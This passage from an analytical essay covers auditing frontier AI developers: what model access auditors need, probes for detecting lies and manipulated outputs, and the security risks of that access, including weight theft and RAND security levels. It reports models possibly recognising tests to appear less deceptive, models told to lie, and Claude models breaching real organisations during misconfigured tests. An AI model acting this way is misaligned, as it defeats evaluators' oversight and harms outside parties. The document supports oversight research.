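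In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), the blogger mathbabe, who audits algorithms commercially, raises a more basic objection and answers the paper's criticisms of black-box methods one by one. She argues that an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and that the people who fix the problem should find out why. An auditor paid to do both, she says, would have a conflict of interest. She also doesn't have to guess at inputs, because she can use all the historical data on how the algorithm treated real people.

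This objection is strong when an algorithm has already made thousands of decisions about patients or job applicants. It is weaker for catastrophic misuse, where the company wants to find the failure before it happens. But it still narrows the case for white-box access, because an auditor who only has to decide whether a safeguard fails can stop once she has a prompt that defeats it.

### Recommendations for dangerous-capability tests

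Charnock and colleagues propose matching access to the risk of the release. They suggest black-box access and basic information about the model for a minor update or a new model that poses little systemic risk, and grey-box access and fuller information for a significant jump in capabilities. White-box access and comprehensive information might suit a step-change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the test results. They relate these three packages to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it in detail.

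Even the lowest package is fairly generous. It includes the helpful-only version, raw reasoning, the option to switch off classifiers, and at least 20 business days of access. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests but usually can't design new ones or repeat those that failed for technical reasons. An internal auditor isn't limited to a week, but she will need the company to keep the tested version available throughout her audit.

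The paper concedes that deeper access increases security risks. An evaluator could misuse a helpful-only model, leak ways to bypass a safeguard, or carry know-how from one developer to another. That last risk is smaller for an auditor on staff than for a hired specialist with several clients, although employees change jobs too. The paper also acknowledges that setting up safe access takes staff time, and that companies may have few people available with the right experience. It suggests that companies appoint a liaison, and that they follow common standards to avoid negotiating each evaluation from scratch.

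Charnock and colleagues think that grey-box access is "clearly within reach" and that companies can manage most of the risks with methods from other industries. Their view is plausible but rests largely on analogy. They acknowledge that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model, so nobody had measured its practical burdens or what evaluators could find with it.

They also doubt that one kind of access can replace another. They argue that a backdoor may be very hard to find with queries, even for an evaluator who has the whole training dataset. Yet they suggest elsewhere that token probabilities could partly make up for a short evaluation, because these give more precise results from fewer samples. Experiments are needed to determine how well such substitutions work.

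### Trading access for data and compute

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure this in November 2026. Their simulated auditor wants to know some property ψ of a model. She collects information *S* from the model and gives it to a probe *h*, which returns an estimate, ψ̂ = *h*(*S*). Three resources limit her:

- access ℓ, which determines what *S* contains: outputs only, then raw scores or token probabilities, then hidden layers, starting with the one closest to the output
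- data *n*, the number of queries
- compute *p*, the number of parameters in the probe

For each combination *r* = (ℓ, *n*, *p*), the researchers trained probes and recorded the best score, *P*(*r*). They drew level curves, which join combinations with equal scores. An auditor can make up for less access with more data, without lowering the score, where a curve runs from high access and little data to low access and plenty of data. If the curves run parallel to the data axis, more data doesn't help. *P*(*r*) is a lower bound, because a better kind of probe might score higher with the same resources.

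The first task was to estimate a classifier's fairness gap, which is the difference between its average predictions for two groups:

Δ = |E[*f*(*x*) | *a* = 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | *a* = 0]|

Here *f*(*x*) is the prediction for a person with characteristics *x*, and *a* is the person's group. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers and gave the auditor between 4 and 100 queries to estimate each gap. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, which the auditor already sees.

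In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The probe's AUROC measures how well it separated honest from manipulated responses, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor who saw only the final prediction scored about 0.5, however much data or compute she had. On average, access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, the last hidden layer then added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first layer another 0.05. The total was roughly 0.69, which is far from reliable detection.

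The value of access also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. In the main experiment, the developer picked a substitute input with a similar level of confidence. With a cruder method, which took the nearest input with the opposite answer, an auditor could detect almost all the manipulation from the raw score alone. Such inputs lie close to the boundary between the two answers, so their scores are suspiciously near zero.

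The third task is closest to frontier AI. The auditor had to tell whether replies from four open language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, were lies. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output added 0.13 to the score on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Thirty times as much data almost made up for having no hidden layers. The probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 labelled transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, they scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

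These probes needed little internal information. The researchers averaged each layer's activations over the whole reply and compressed each average to 256 numbers, down from 8,192 in the two largest models. A company could perhaps give its auditors a similar summary of one layer instead of the full activations. The study didn't examine what a thief could learn from such a summary.

The probes were trained on models that followed an instruction to deceive, and they didn't learn to detect lying in general. With the most data and full access, they scored 0.99 on that kind of lie but only 0.67 on kinds they hadn't seen. In one of the new settings, models lied by choosing wrong answers to hazardous questions from users who stated a harmful purpose, and the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More training transcripts tended to make performance on new lies slightly worse,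 and more access sometimes did too. The probes may partly have learned to recognise the instruction to deceive, which wouldn't help them detect lies told without one.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and compute can substitute for one another. Their results only partly support this. In the fairness task, access made little difference, so there was little to substitute for. In the manipulation task, no amount of data could make up for having only the lowest level of access. Only lie detection showed something like a trade-off, and it varied by model. For Mistral's model, more data could make up for the lack of access to hidden layers.

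The first two tasks used classifiers with five inputs, which are far simpler than any frontier model. The level curves show the best of 64 runs on the test data, but a real auditor wouldn't know which of her runs was best. The study measured "compute" only by the size of the probe, so its finding that compute helped little in lie detection doesn't show how much computing power an auditor needs to run an AI agent through long tasks. The study also didn't cover fine-tuning or access to the weights. A company therefore can't use it to determine how much access its auditors need to look for a dormant ability to make weapons.

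### Whether checking the company's evaluators is enough

One could argue that an internal auditor needs none of this access, because she only has to check how the company's evaluators chose, ran and reported their tests. If she ran her own capability tests, she would become a second evaluation team, and someone else would have to check her work.

In the list of techniques by Casper and colleagues, no degree of model access lets an auditor assess the developer's methods, because that requires documentation. Full internal reports and transcripts also help to explain low scores. Charnock and colleagues point out that these records could expose a company that reports results only with safeguards switched on, which would make the model look less dangerous than it is.

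To verify claims about process, an auditor can check the evaluators' work, and querying the model would add almost nothing. She can confirm from records that the company set its danger thresholds before it saw the results, gave the model the planned number of attempts, and told the board about the worst findings. Checking the work is also enough to reject some claims about the model itself. If the transcripts show that the testing software crashed in half the runs, she can reject the claim that the model lacks the capability being tested without running anything herself.

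Transcripts are not enough to verify a claim that the model is safe, because they contain only what the evaluators tried. They may show that 50 competent attempts to get help with a cyberattack failed, but not whether a better prompt or a little fine-tuning would have succeeded. An experienced auditor might notice that nobody tried fine-tuning, but she needs somebody to do it to learn what it would have revealed. If she asks the same evaluators, she depends on people who have already concluded that the model is safe. A specialist from outside the evaluation team should do the fine-tuning instead, through an interface on the company's own machines.

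The auditor also can't take the evaluators' results on trust when she is auditing their honesty or care. In the manipulation experiment, someone who saw only the reported predictions had no way to detect substitution. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access because it provides concrete evidence about the system under audit. That seems right here, and a modest amount of access is enough. She could pick 60 results at random from a large test and have them rerun. If 5% of all the results were false, the chance that her sample would include at least one is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. Because a model's answers can vary between runs, she should have each item rerun several times before treating a difference as suspicious.

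The evaluation team should not run the sample itself, because it could repeat the original error or choose a more flattering version of the model. The auditor should choose the items herself, keep them secret until the run, and watch an engineer from another team run them. She then needs to confirm that the model tested is the version the company deployed. She can do all this without holding the weights or reading the model's internal states.

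Even honest and competent evaluators could be wrong if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is too optimistic about models that can do this when it describes black-box audit results as guaranteed to be faithful to how a system behaves in practice. Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluator Apollo Research was concerned that test recognition might explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. Rerunning the tests wouldn't help, since the model could recognise them again. Raw reasoning may show that the model suspects a test, although a model need not write down everything that affects its answer. An auditor with white-box access could also look for signs of deception in the model's internal states, but a detector that scores 0.99 on one kind of lie and 0.67 on others can't establish whether the model is honest.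 She shouldn't treat a clean result as evidence of honesty unless the detector has worked on lies unlike those it was trained on.

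## Estimating the security risk that an auditor's access adds

The risk that an auditor's access adds is the chance of a serious leak with her access minus the chance without it. It therefore depends on how many people already have access, as well as on how dangerous the information is. If 200 engineers can already read a model's weights, one more reader raises the chance of a leak less than she would if only two people could. An audit can also add risk by creating new sensitive material. For example, it might gather into one list unfixed security weaknesses that were previously recorded only in scattered tickets, and a thief would find that list more useful than any of the tickets.

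A company can estimate the risk that a single request adds by asking what could leak, who would want it, roughly how it might get out, how long the access lasts, and whether the company can withdraw that access. Suppose an auditor makes two requests. The first is to spend two weeks reading six months of weight-access logs on a company laptop, with the server names replaced by codes. The second is to have a hired specialist spend a month fine-tuning a helpful-only version of the model to see whether a dangerous ability emerges.

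A leak of the logs would mainly help somebody who was already planning to steal the weights. Few people are, but the company worries about them most. To get the logs, they would have to take over the auditor's account or laptop during her two weeks of access, or persuade her to help. Afterwards the company closes the account, and she will remember little from several thousand lines of coded entries.

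The fine-tuning request is riskier in almost every respect. The specialist would learn how to bring out abilities that the company wants to suppress. Criminals and extremists could use that knowledge, as well as states. The knowledge might leak through the specialist's firm as well as the company's systems. The company can close the interface after a month, but the specialist will still know what worked. If the company labelled both requests "sensitive" and treated them alike, it would probably be too strict about the logs or too lax about the fine-tuning.

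### The Royal United Services Institute's matrix

The most detailed public comparison of different kinds of access comes from a taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports the results of three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and of consultations with individual experts. The 39 experts who contributed included evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and people from frontier AI companies.

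The taskforce sorted the dangers into seven categories. Someone might steal a working copy of the model, learn enough about its training to build a similar one, alter the model itself, or bypass its safeguards. Sensitive material might leak by accident. An attacker might obtain an evaluator's credentials, such as a password, or exploit access that stayed open after the agreed period. Hurel and colleagues add "weaponisation", the use of the model to do real harm, as a possible result of the others.

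Their matrix rates most combinations of eight kinds of access with these dangers. A rating is high if the attacker would rely mainly on the access and find the attack much harder without it. The rating is medium if the access helps noticeably, and low if the access helps only indirectly.

| Kind of access | Dangers rated high |
| --- | --- |
| Changing the model's internals | Altering the model, getting round safeguards, weaponisation, access left open |
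| Reading the model's internals | Theft of the model, accidental exposure |
| Training data | Building a similar model, accidental exposure |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, access left open |
| Querying the model | Getting round safeguards |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Tools and outside connections | Access left open |
| Configuration, such as system prompts | None |

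Hurel and colleagues conclude that changing a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access, and that querying the model and seeing evaluation results are the least risky overall. This is fairly good news for internal auditors, who mostly read records. But evaluation results get a high rating for accidental exposure, because they may describe known weaknesses and the methods used to find them. The ranking also depends on what a company fears most. For theft of the model, Hurel and colleagues rate the risk from reading the internals as high and from changing them as only medium.

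They also conclude that stolen credentials and access left open make every kind of access more dangerous. This seems right, but their ratings only partly support it. Their matrix lists access left open as not applicable to training data, evaluation results or reading the internals. That is odd, because an auditor's forgotten account could give access to new evaluation results for months after her work ended.

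The ratings are expert judgements informed by research and published incidents, and Hurel and colleagues call them "merely indicative rather than conclusive". Some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of the real incidents the paper cites did not involve evaluators. A high rating means only that the access would matter a great deal to an attack, and does not measure how likely the attack is. Google supported the project, and frontier companies, which have an interest in how risky outside access appears, took part in the workshops. There is no obvious sign that this involvement slanted the result, since the paper argues for making access easier to grant safely.

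The taskforce considered only outside evaluators of closed models, so a company has to adjust the ratings for its internal auditors. An auditor on staff uses the company's own machines and accounts, which removes the risk of a second organisation losing the data. Gomez and colleagues therefore rate the information-security risk as low for an in-house audit team, medium for a team that brings in outside specialists, and high for a fully outsourced function. However, access left open after an audit may be a bigger problem with employees, because they move from one audit to the next without the contract end date that would prompt somebody to close an outside evaluator's account.

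### RAND's security levels

The added risk also depends on which attackers the company can already keep out. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposed a scale for this, after interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them at frontier AI companies. The report concentrates on weights because a thief who has them can run the model without the enormous amounts of data and computing power needed to build an equivalent one. The thief needs only the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to produce answers, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. Irregular, a security-testing firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct lines of attack in it.

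The scale has five levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the kind of attacker that the company's security could probably stop. The table follows the definitions that Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reprint in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
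| SL2 | Professional making a moderate or untargeted attempt | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million (an insider has fewer resources but more access) |
| SL4 | Leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | One of the most capable states, on a top priority | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

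RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the other levels, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such attacks rather than one that probably would.

SL3 is the first level that covers insiders. Below it, a company couldn't claim to withstand a dishonest auditor, so it would have to trust each extra person with access to the weights. Even SL3 wouldn't cover an auditor recruited by a major intelligence agency, because stopping an operation with the agency's money and expertise would require SL4 or SL5.

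Few companies have said publicly where they stand on this scale. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, reviewed what they had said by August 2025. Google DeepMind said that it had implemented SL2. According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI said that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks but didn't say which attackers it could stop, and he guessed that its security was slightly above SL2. Anthropic's own standard excluded insiders who had, or could request, "access to systems that process model weights". He thought this exclusion dubious, because an attacker can often break into an insider's account. The exclusion is also a problem for audits, because the standard wouldn't cover an auditor who had access to those systems.

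Anthropic has since changed its policy to require that its security protect against insider threats, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the version that took effect in February 2026. Anthropic also recommends SL4 for the whole industry, including protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. That is an aim, and Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap acknowledges that the company needs to "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness in several areas, with security listed first. An outside estimate in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. No leading company appears to have published a current self-rating on RAND's scale with supporting evidence.

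SL5 seems out of reach for now. Blockchain News reports that Anthropic cited a RAND finding that it is "currently not possible", and *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, describes work on a standard for achieving it. A company should therefore assume that the most capable states could steal its weights if they tried hard enough, whether or not it has auditors. An auditor's account matters against such an attacker mainly if it makes the theft noticeably easier to carry out or harder to detect.

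### An invented example with numbers

Suppose that each person who can read the weights has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a theft, whether through dishonesty, a mistake or a stolen password. The figure is invented. Suppose also that these chances are independent. With *n* readers, the chance of at least one theft in a year is

1 − 0.999^*n*

A company with 200 readers has an 18.1% chance of a theft each year, and giving five auditors access for the whole year raises it to 18.5%. A company with 20 readers starts at 2.0%, and the same five auditors raise it to 2.5%. The increases are similar, at 0.4 and 0.5 percentage points, but at the second company a theft becomes about a quarter more likely.

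Even with five auditors, the careful company's risk is less than a seventh of the other company's, so the added risk is a weak reason to keep auditors out. A company with 200 readers that refused to admit five auditors on security grounds would be addressing only a small part of its risk. It could reduce that risk far more by reviewing whether all 200 need access.

Time limits greatly reduce the added risk. If the five auditors have access for four weeks instead of a year, they add about 0.04 points at the company with 20 readers and 0.03 at the company with 200.

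All these figures depend on the invented rate. If the rate were 0.01%, the five auditors would add about 0.05 percentage points over a full year at either company. No measured rate seems to exist, and a company that had suffered no known thefts couldn't easily tell 0.1% from 0.01%.

Giving everyone the same rate also hides differences between people. An administrator who can copy files is more dangerous than an auditor who can only view them, but a hired specialist who logs in from a badly protected laptop could be riskier than most employees. An auditor who reads only approval records can't copy the weights, so her rate for this kind of theft should be close to zero.

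Independence is the less realistic assumption. If an attacker broke into the system everybody uses to read the weights, all 200 readers' access would be exposed together, and five more readers would add almost no risk. If the five auditors all worked for one outside firm, a break-in there might expose all five accounts, so the firm's security would matter more than the number of auditors it sent. Attackers will also look for the weakest account, so one careless auditor could add more risk than five careful ones.

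Finally, the four-week figure depends on the assumption that risk grows in proportion to time. This is plausible for password theft, which becomes more likely the longer the account exists, but less plausible for a dishonest auditor, who might need only an afternoon to steal information. Shortening her access from a year to four weeks would then reduce the risk very little.

### Know-how that an auditor takes away

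Time limits also do little about what people remember. Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluators could carry tacit knowledge between developers. People gain this knowledge from experience and may not have written it down, such as which of two training methods wasted money.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied a related problem, the theft or leakage of "algorithmic insights", their term for the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. They consulted 20 experts through a workshop and follow-up interviews. Some of the most valuable insights are small enough to pass on in a short conversation. The experts were most concerned about leaks through people, including employees who give something away at a conference or a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also observe that the risk of a leak generally grows with the number of employees and contractors who work with an insight.

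Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while someone who learns a better training method can apply it to every model they build afterwards, if they have the computing power, data and engineers. A rival AI company has all of these, so a specialist with several AI companies as clients deserves particular attention. She could pass one client's methods to another without being dishonest, because she may suggest an approach she has seen work and not remember where she learned it.

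Some transfers of this kind are good, such as when a specialist learns at one company how to spot a badly run capability test and uses that skill at the next. The audited company should worry more about its training methods and details of its safeguards that would help somebody get round them. It can also consider how long a secret will stay valuable. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some innovations give an advantage for only a few weeks, while others may do so for years. If competitors will probably discover a method before the specialist starts her next job, her knowing it adds little risk.

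An auditor who checks access logs or incident reports may never see this kind of information. She is more likely to learn it while interviewing researchers or sitting in on their meetings, which a company might otherwise consider safer than giving her a file. The company should therefore count conversations as access when it estimates the risk of a request.

### What has gone wrong so far

The best-known leak of a leading model followed its release to outside researchers. In February 2023, Meta gave its language model LLaMA to researchers it had approved, and the full model, including the weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues classify this as accidental exposure, caused by human and technical errors and inadequate protection. That describes Meta's part, but somebody presumably put the files online deliberately. RAND counts at least one case, and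 arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

The LLaMA leak is strong evidence against giving outsiders copies of the weights. Approving recipients didn't help once the files had left Meta's control, because Meta couldn't withdraw them. The leak is much weaker evidence about an auditor who reads logs on a company machine, since she never holds the weights. It is relevant to her if the company emails her records or lets her download them, because those copies are as hard to recall as Meta's files were.

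In 2026, models under test caused security breaches. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. The Hugging Face break-in also began with a test.

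These cases show that testing a capable model can harm outsiders even if nobody steals anything. This risk arises whether an outside evaluator or the company's own staff runs the test. An auditor who only reads the transcripts afterwards doesn't add to it, because she isn't running the model. But if she has some of the hacking tests rerun to check the reported scores, the rerun could go wrong in the same way as the original. The company should include that risk in its estimate and check the test environment again before the rerun, even if the first run caused no trouble.

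Other failures more closely resemble what could go wrong with an auditor who has an account and a set of documents. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, access that Anthropic had given to an outside contractor reportedly allowed an unauthorised group to reach its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day the company announced a limited release. The contractor isn't described as an auditor, and reaching a model is less serious than taking its weights, but the case shows how unauthorised people can come to use an outsider's access. Hurel and colleagues describe another Anthropic contractor that left a folder open to anyone. The folder contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning the company's AI, and there was no evidence of misuse.

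Employees can also misuse records they are allowed to see. In 2025, as Hurel and colleagues note, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets about the computing systems on which the company trains its AI. The case shows that taking information other than model weights can lead to prosecution. It is probably the most relevant case for internal auditors, who would also have legitimate access to documents that a competitor would want. None of these public cases involves an internal auditor, but that is weak evidence of low risk, since hardly any internal auditors are known to have had such access.

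### Whether an audit can lower the risk

The estimate so far counts only the security risk that an audit adds, but audits can also reduce that risk by finding weak controls before an attacker does. Gomez and colleagues say an internal audit should test access controls, monitoring and the protection of weights, among other things, and note that auditors can borrow well-established methods from ordinary IT security. Such a test might have caught the vulnerabilities that Equifax left unpatched.

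In the invented example, five auditors with access to the weights for a year would cancel out the risk they add if they found five accounts with the same access that nobody needs and the company closed them promptly. They could also cancel it out by recommending a control that makes everyone with access, themselves included, less likely to cause a theft. With 200 other readers, each person's chance would have to fall by about 2.4%, from 0.1% to just under 0.098%. With 20 other readers, it would have to fall by 20%. So the reply is much stronger at a company with many readers and loose controls than at one that has already tightened them.

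Weaknesses of this kind are probably common. Experts in the assessment by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged that even amateurs could exploit exposed credentials, badly configured systems and the risks posed by former employees. These attacks work mainly because the defender has made a mistake, and an auditor can find many such mistakes by comparing a list of accounts with a list of current staff. She doesn't need access to the weights to do that, so an audit that could considerably lower the risk of theft might add very little to it.

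The benefit depends on management fixing what the auditor finds. Until then, the company has the same weaknesses as before, plus a report that describes them. Nobody seems to have measured how often internal audits prevent thefts at AI companies, so a company can't assume that its auditors make it safer overall.

The reply is also weaker for audits of dangerous-capability tests. Auditors may need a helpful-only model or the text of working attacks, and even an excellent audit of the tests would do little to stop a thief. The audit is valuable because the board can learn from it whether the model is as safe as management claims. The company then has to weigh a higher risk of theft against better knowledge of the model's dangers, and it can't settle that by calculating from the number of readers.

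## Deciding who gets access and what happens when it is refused

The risk of granting a request depends heavily on who makes it. Weight-access logs are probably safer with an employee on a company laptop than with a consultant who also works for two rival developers. But the employee has more to lose if the logs show that her employer's security is poor. The choice of auditors therefore affects both how much the board can trust the audit and how likely the company's secrets are to leak.

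### Employees, hired specialists or both

Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff internal audit. An in-house function consists mainly of employees. In a co-sourced function, employees keep control of the charter, the audit plan and the methods, and hire specialists for particular audits. In an outsourced function, an outside firm does most or all of the work and the company keeps only a coordinator.

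| Staffing | Independence | Expertise | Exposure of secrets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-house | Can report to the board, but outsiders may think the company is marking its own homework | Knows the systems and can follow repairs over time, but may have to learn how to audit | Low, because staff work inside the company's own security |
| Co-sourced | Outside specialists visibly take part in the most important audits | Combines knowledge of the company with specialist skills | Medium, because some material has to reach outsiders |
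| Outsourced | Looks very independent, unless the firm also sells the company consulting or tools | Experienced at auditing, but knows less about the company's technology and habits | High, or else the audit is too constrained to be worth much |

Some authors favour a chief audit executive who works for the company and can call in specialists. She can read the most sensitive files without their leaving the company, and decide how much each specialist sees. She can hire an expert in sabotage tests for a single audit, and change the mix of skills as the company's models become more capable.

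A company can change its arrangement later. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Monzo, a British online bank, which moved between 2018 and 2024 from a fully outsourced function to a co-sourced one and then to a largely in-house one. That order is convenient for a young bank but risky for an AI developer, which would share the most secrets with outsiders at the start, when it had the least practice in controlling what auditors see.

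Relying on insiders is a problem because the people a company can most easily trust with secrets also depend on it most. An employee has passed the company's background checks, works on machines it monitors, and would lose her job if she leaked. She could also lose her job, or a promotion, if she embarrassed a powerful executive. If the company pays her partly in shares, a report that delays a major release could cost her money.

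The board controls the chief audit executive's appointment and removal. This protects her more than it protects her staff, who may hope to move to a better-paid engineering team in a year or two. The company could avoid paying auditors in shares or in bonuses linked to releases. It could also require a cooling-off period before an auditor joins a team she has audited or audits a team she has left. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between AI companies and outside audit firms.

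Outsiders depend on AI companies too. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its subsidised use of AI products give it a reason to stay on good terms with the developers. METR says it takes no other payment from AI companies or their employees, but it also disclosed that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company staff. The consulting firm Accenture, which supplies embedded evaluators to Anthropic, has a separate business relationship with the company to promote its products. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

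Who can end an auditor's work therefore matters more than whether she is an employee. A chief audit executive whom only the board can dismiss may be freer than an outside firm whose contract an executive renews every year. This supports Gomez and colleagues' choice, as long as the board uses its power and the audit committee (the directors who oversee audit) approves the hiring of specialists for audits of senior management.

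Their case for co-sourcing has a weakness, though. They rate it highly for independence because outside experts take part, but they also suggest that the company could show its most sensitive material only to internal auditors, or even to the chief audit executive alone, while specialists rely on checklists and validated answers. For that material, a company can't get the full benefit of both restricted access and outside review. A specialist who has not seen the forensic record of a break-in, for example, adds little assurance beyond the chief audit executive's account of it.

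At least one outside specialist should therefore see the evidence behind any conclusion that the company wants outsiders to believe. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing some material on site with only part of an audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Sharing the evidence with one specialist in this way exposes it to one more person, who can then say whether it supports the conclusion.

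### Tiers of access, and what they can hide

Even within one team, few auditors need to see everything. Gomez and colleagues propose two tiers. Generalist auditors would have read-only access, through the company's ordinary systems, to governance documents, policies, and personnel and finance records. Technical evaluators could examine model weights, red-team logs, dangerous-capability tests and the forensic records of security incidents, but only in clean rooms, which are monitored environments that data cannot leave.

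The technical tier is too broad for everyone in it to have the same access. An auditor who investigates a break-in needs the forensic records but not the weights, and someone who checks test scores may need neither. A company could instead treat the tier as a list of vetted people and give each person only the access their current audit requires.

The boundary between the tiers can also hinder simple tests, such as comparing accounts with current staff. Someone has to see both lists to do this test, but the staff list is in the personnel records, which generalists read, and the company may treat the list of accounts as security information for technical auditors.

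That omission is easy to notice because the test does not happen. A worse problem arises when each auditor completes her part and finds nothing wrong. Suppose a company tested a model's ability to help with weapons on 3 March, trained it further on 10 March, and released it on 20 March. One auditor reads the board minutes and sees that the directors approved the release after reading the test results. Another reads the test logs and confirms that the evaluators did competent work. A third checks that the right manager authorised the extra training. All three report that the controls worked, but the company released a version of the model that nobody had tested.

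The number of such gaps grows quickly as a company divides its information into more compartments. Five compartments make ten pairs. If each of five auditors can see only one compartment, none of them can compare any pair directly. If each can see two, the team can compare at most five of the ten pairs, while a lead auditor cleared for all five compartments can compare every pair.

The most direct remedy is to clear the lead auditor for everything. She could be the chief audit executive, or a technical deputy if the chief audit executive could not interpret the records. She can read her colleagues' working papers and open an original record when two accounts are inconsistent, but she doesn't need standing access and can lose it when the audit ends.

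An auditor who is the only fully cleared person on her team is an unusually valuable target for a spy, and if management wins her over, no colleague can check her work. A second fully cleared person would reduce the risk that she misses or hides something, but would also give spies a second valuable target. The second person could be an outside specialist who reports to the audit committee and reads only the most serious findings.

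Auditors can also find some gaps without sharing secrets. Before the team writes its report, each auditor could list what she assumed about the parts she could not see. In the example, the auditor who read the test logs would write, "I assumed that the model tested on 3 March is the model released on 20 March." The auditor who checked the extra training could correct her without either of them reading the other's files. A shared index of dates and model versions would have the same effect. These methods take little work, but they can't fully replace a lead auditor because they only reveal faults that somebody thinks to write down as an assumption.

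Gomez and colleagues warn of a related problem, that an audit of governance alone can lose track of how the technology actually works. They describe a multi-level audit that examines the model, the surrounding systems and the company's decisions together. A company that divides its auditors too strictly could end up with three separate audits instead.

### A procedure for requests and refusals

The board may have promised its auditors whatever information their mandate requires, but the security team can still think a particular request is dangerous. A company should decide how to settle such disputes before one arises.

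Suppose that somebody tried to copy model weights and a control blocked the attempt. The security team rated the incident as minor, and an auditor wants to know whether that was right. The procedure could work like this (the time limits are only illustrative):

1. The auditor writes down the claim she is testing, which is that the rating follows the company's severity scale.
2. She proposes the least evidence that could show the claim to be false, and states who would read it and for how long. She asks for one technical auditor to have the forensic record for two days.
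3. The security team agrees or objects in writing within three working days. An objection has to describe the harm and how it might come about, so "too sensitive" is not enough. Here, the team writes that the record describes a weakness it has not yet fixed.
4. The team proposes a less exposing alternative, such as a summary. The auditor replies that the people under audit would be writing the summary, and offers to read the original in a supervised room without taking notes.
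5. If they still disagree, an executive who is not responsible for the control decides within five working days and gives written reasons.
6. The chief audit executive can appeal to the audit committee, which decides within ten working days, or sooner if a release depends on the answer.
7. Internal audit records every refusal, together with the objection, the alternatives and the name of whoever decided.

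If the executive misses the deadline, the request should go to the audit committee automatically. Approving it by default would be simpler, but somebody could then get access to a dangerous file because an executive was on holiday. Approval by default is reasonable for ordinary records, such as policies and organisation charts.

An audit committee usually has to decide only whether the stated harm is plausible and whether the alternative would still test the claim. Many directors could not judge a forensic record, so if the decision depends on technical detail, the committee can ask a specialist with no role in the dispute to read the record and advise them, which means the committee learns no more than it needs.

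The committee will sometimes be right to refuse access. For example, if an intruder is still inside the company's network, a new copy of the investigators' notes could help the intruder escape. In that case, postponing access until a fixed date would be better than refusing it altogether. A final refusal is a scope limitation, which the auditor has to take into account in her conclusion.

The record of refusals should include requests that the auditor withdrew under pressure and those that the company approved too late to be useful. Patterns can be more informative than single cases. Suppose the company received 40 requests in a year and refused four, or 10%. If only five of the requests were about weight security and the company refused three of them, it refused 60% of the requests on that subject and about 3% of the rest, and the directors would want to know why. The record itself needs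 some protection, because a list of what the company refuses to show its auditors would interest a thief.

The security team should not make the final decision on an auditor's access when its own controls are under audit. A team with something to hide could raise the same objection as an honest team, and the auditor can't tell which she is dealing with because the evidence is in the file she isn't allowed to read. A team that has missed its own deadlines could also sincerely overestimate the danger of letting anyone see its records.

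Still, the security team usually knows most about how a leak might happen. It should normally set the conditions for an auditor's access, such as the room, the machine and the hours, and the head of security should be able to argue the team's case directly to the audit committee. The head of security could also be allowed to halt access for a few days in an emergency, provided the audit committee hears about it at once. When the audit concerns another team's work, such as the design of dangerous-capability tests, the security team has less reason to hide anything, so its objections deserve more weight.

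### Precedents from bank supervision and inspectors general

US bank supervision is a precedent for controlling who reads sensitive information. Federal Reserve examiners write reports and ratings that could cause a panic if customers read them. The Federal Reserve's rules, in part 261 of Title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations, call these confidential supervisory information and treat them as the regulator's property, even when a copy is in the bank's files. Because the rules restrict information by role, purpose and sensitivity, Gomez and colleagues cite them as a model for tiered access.

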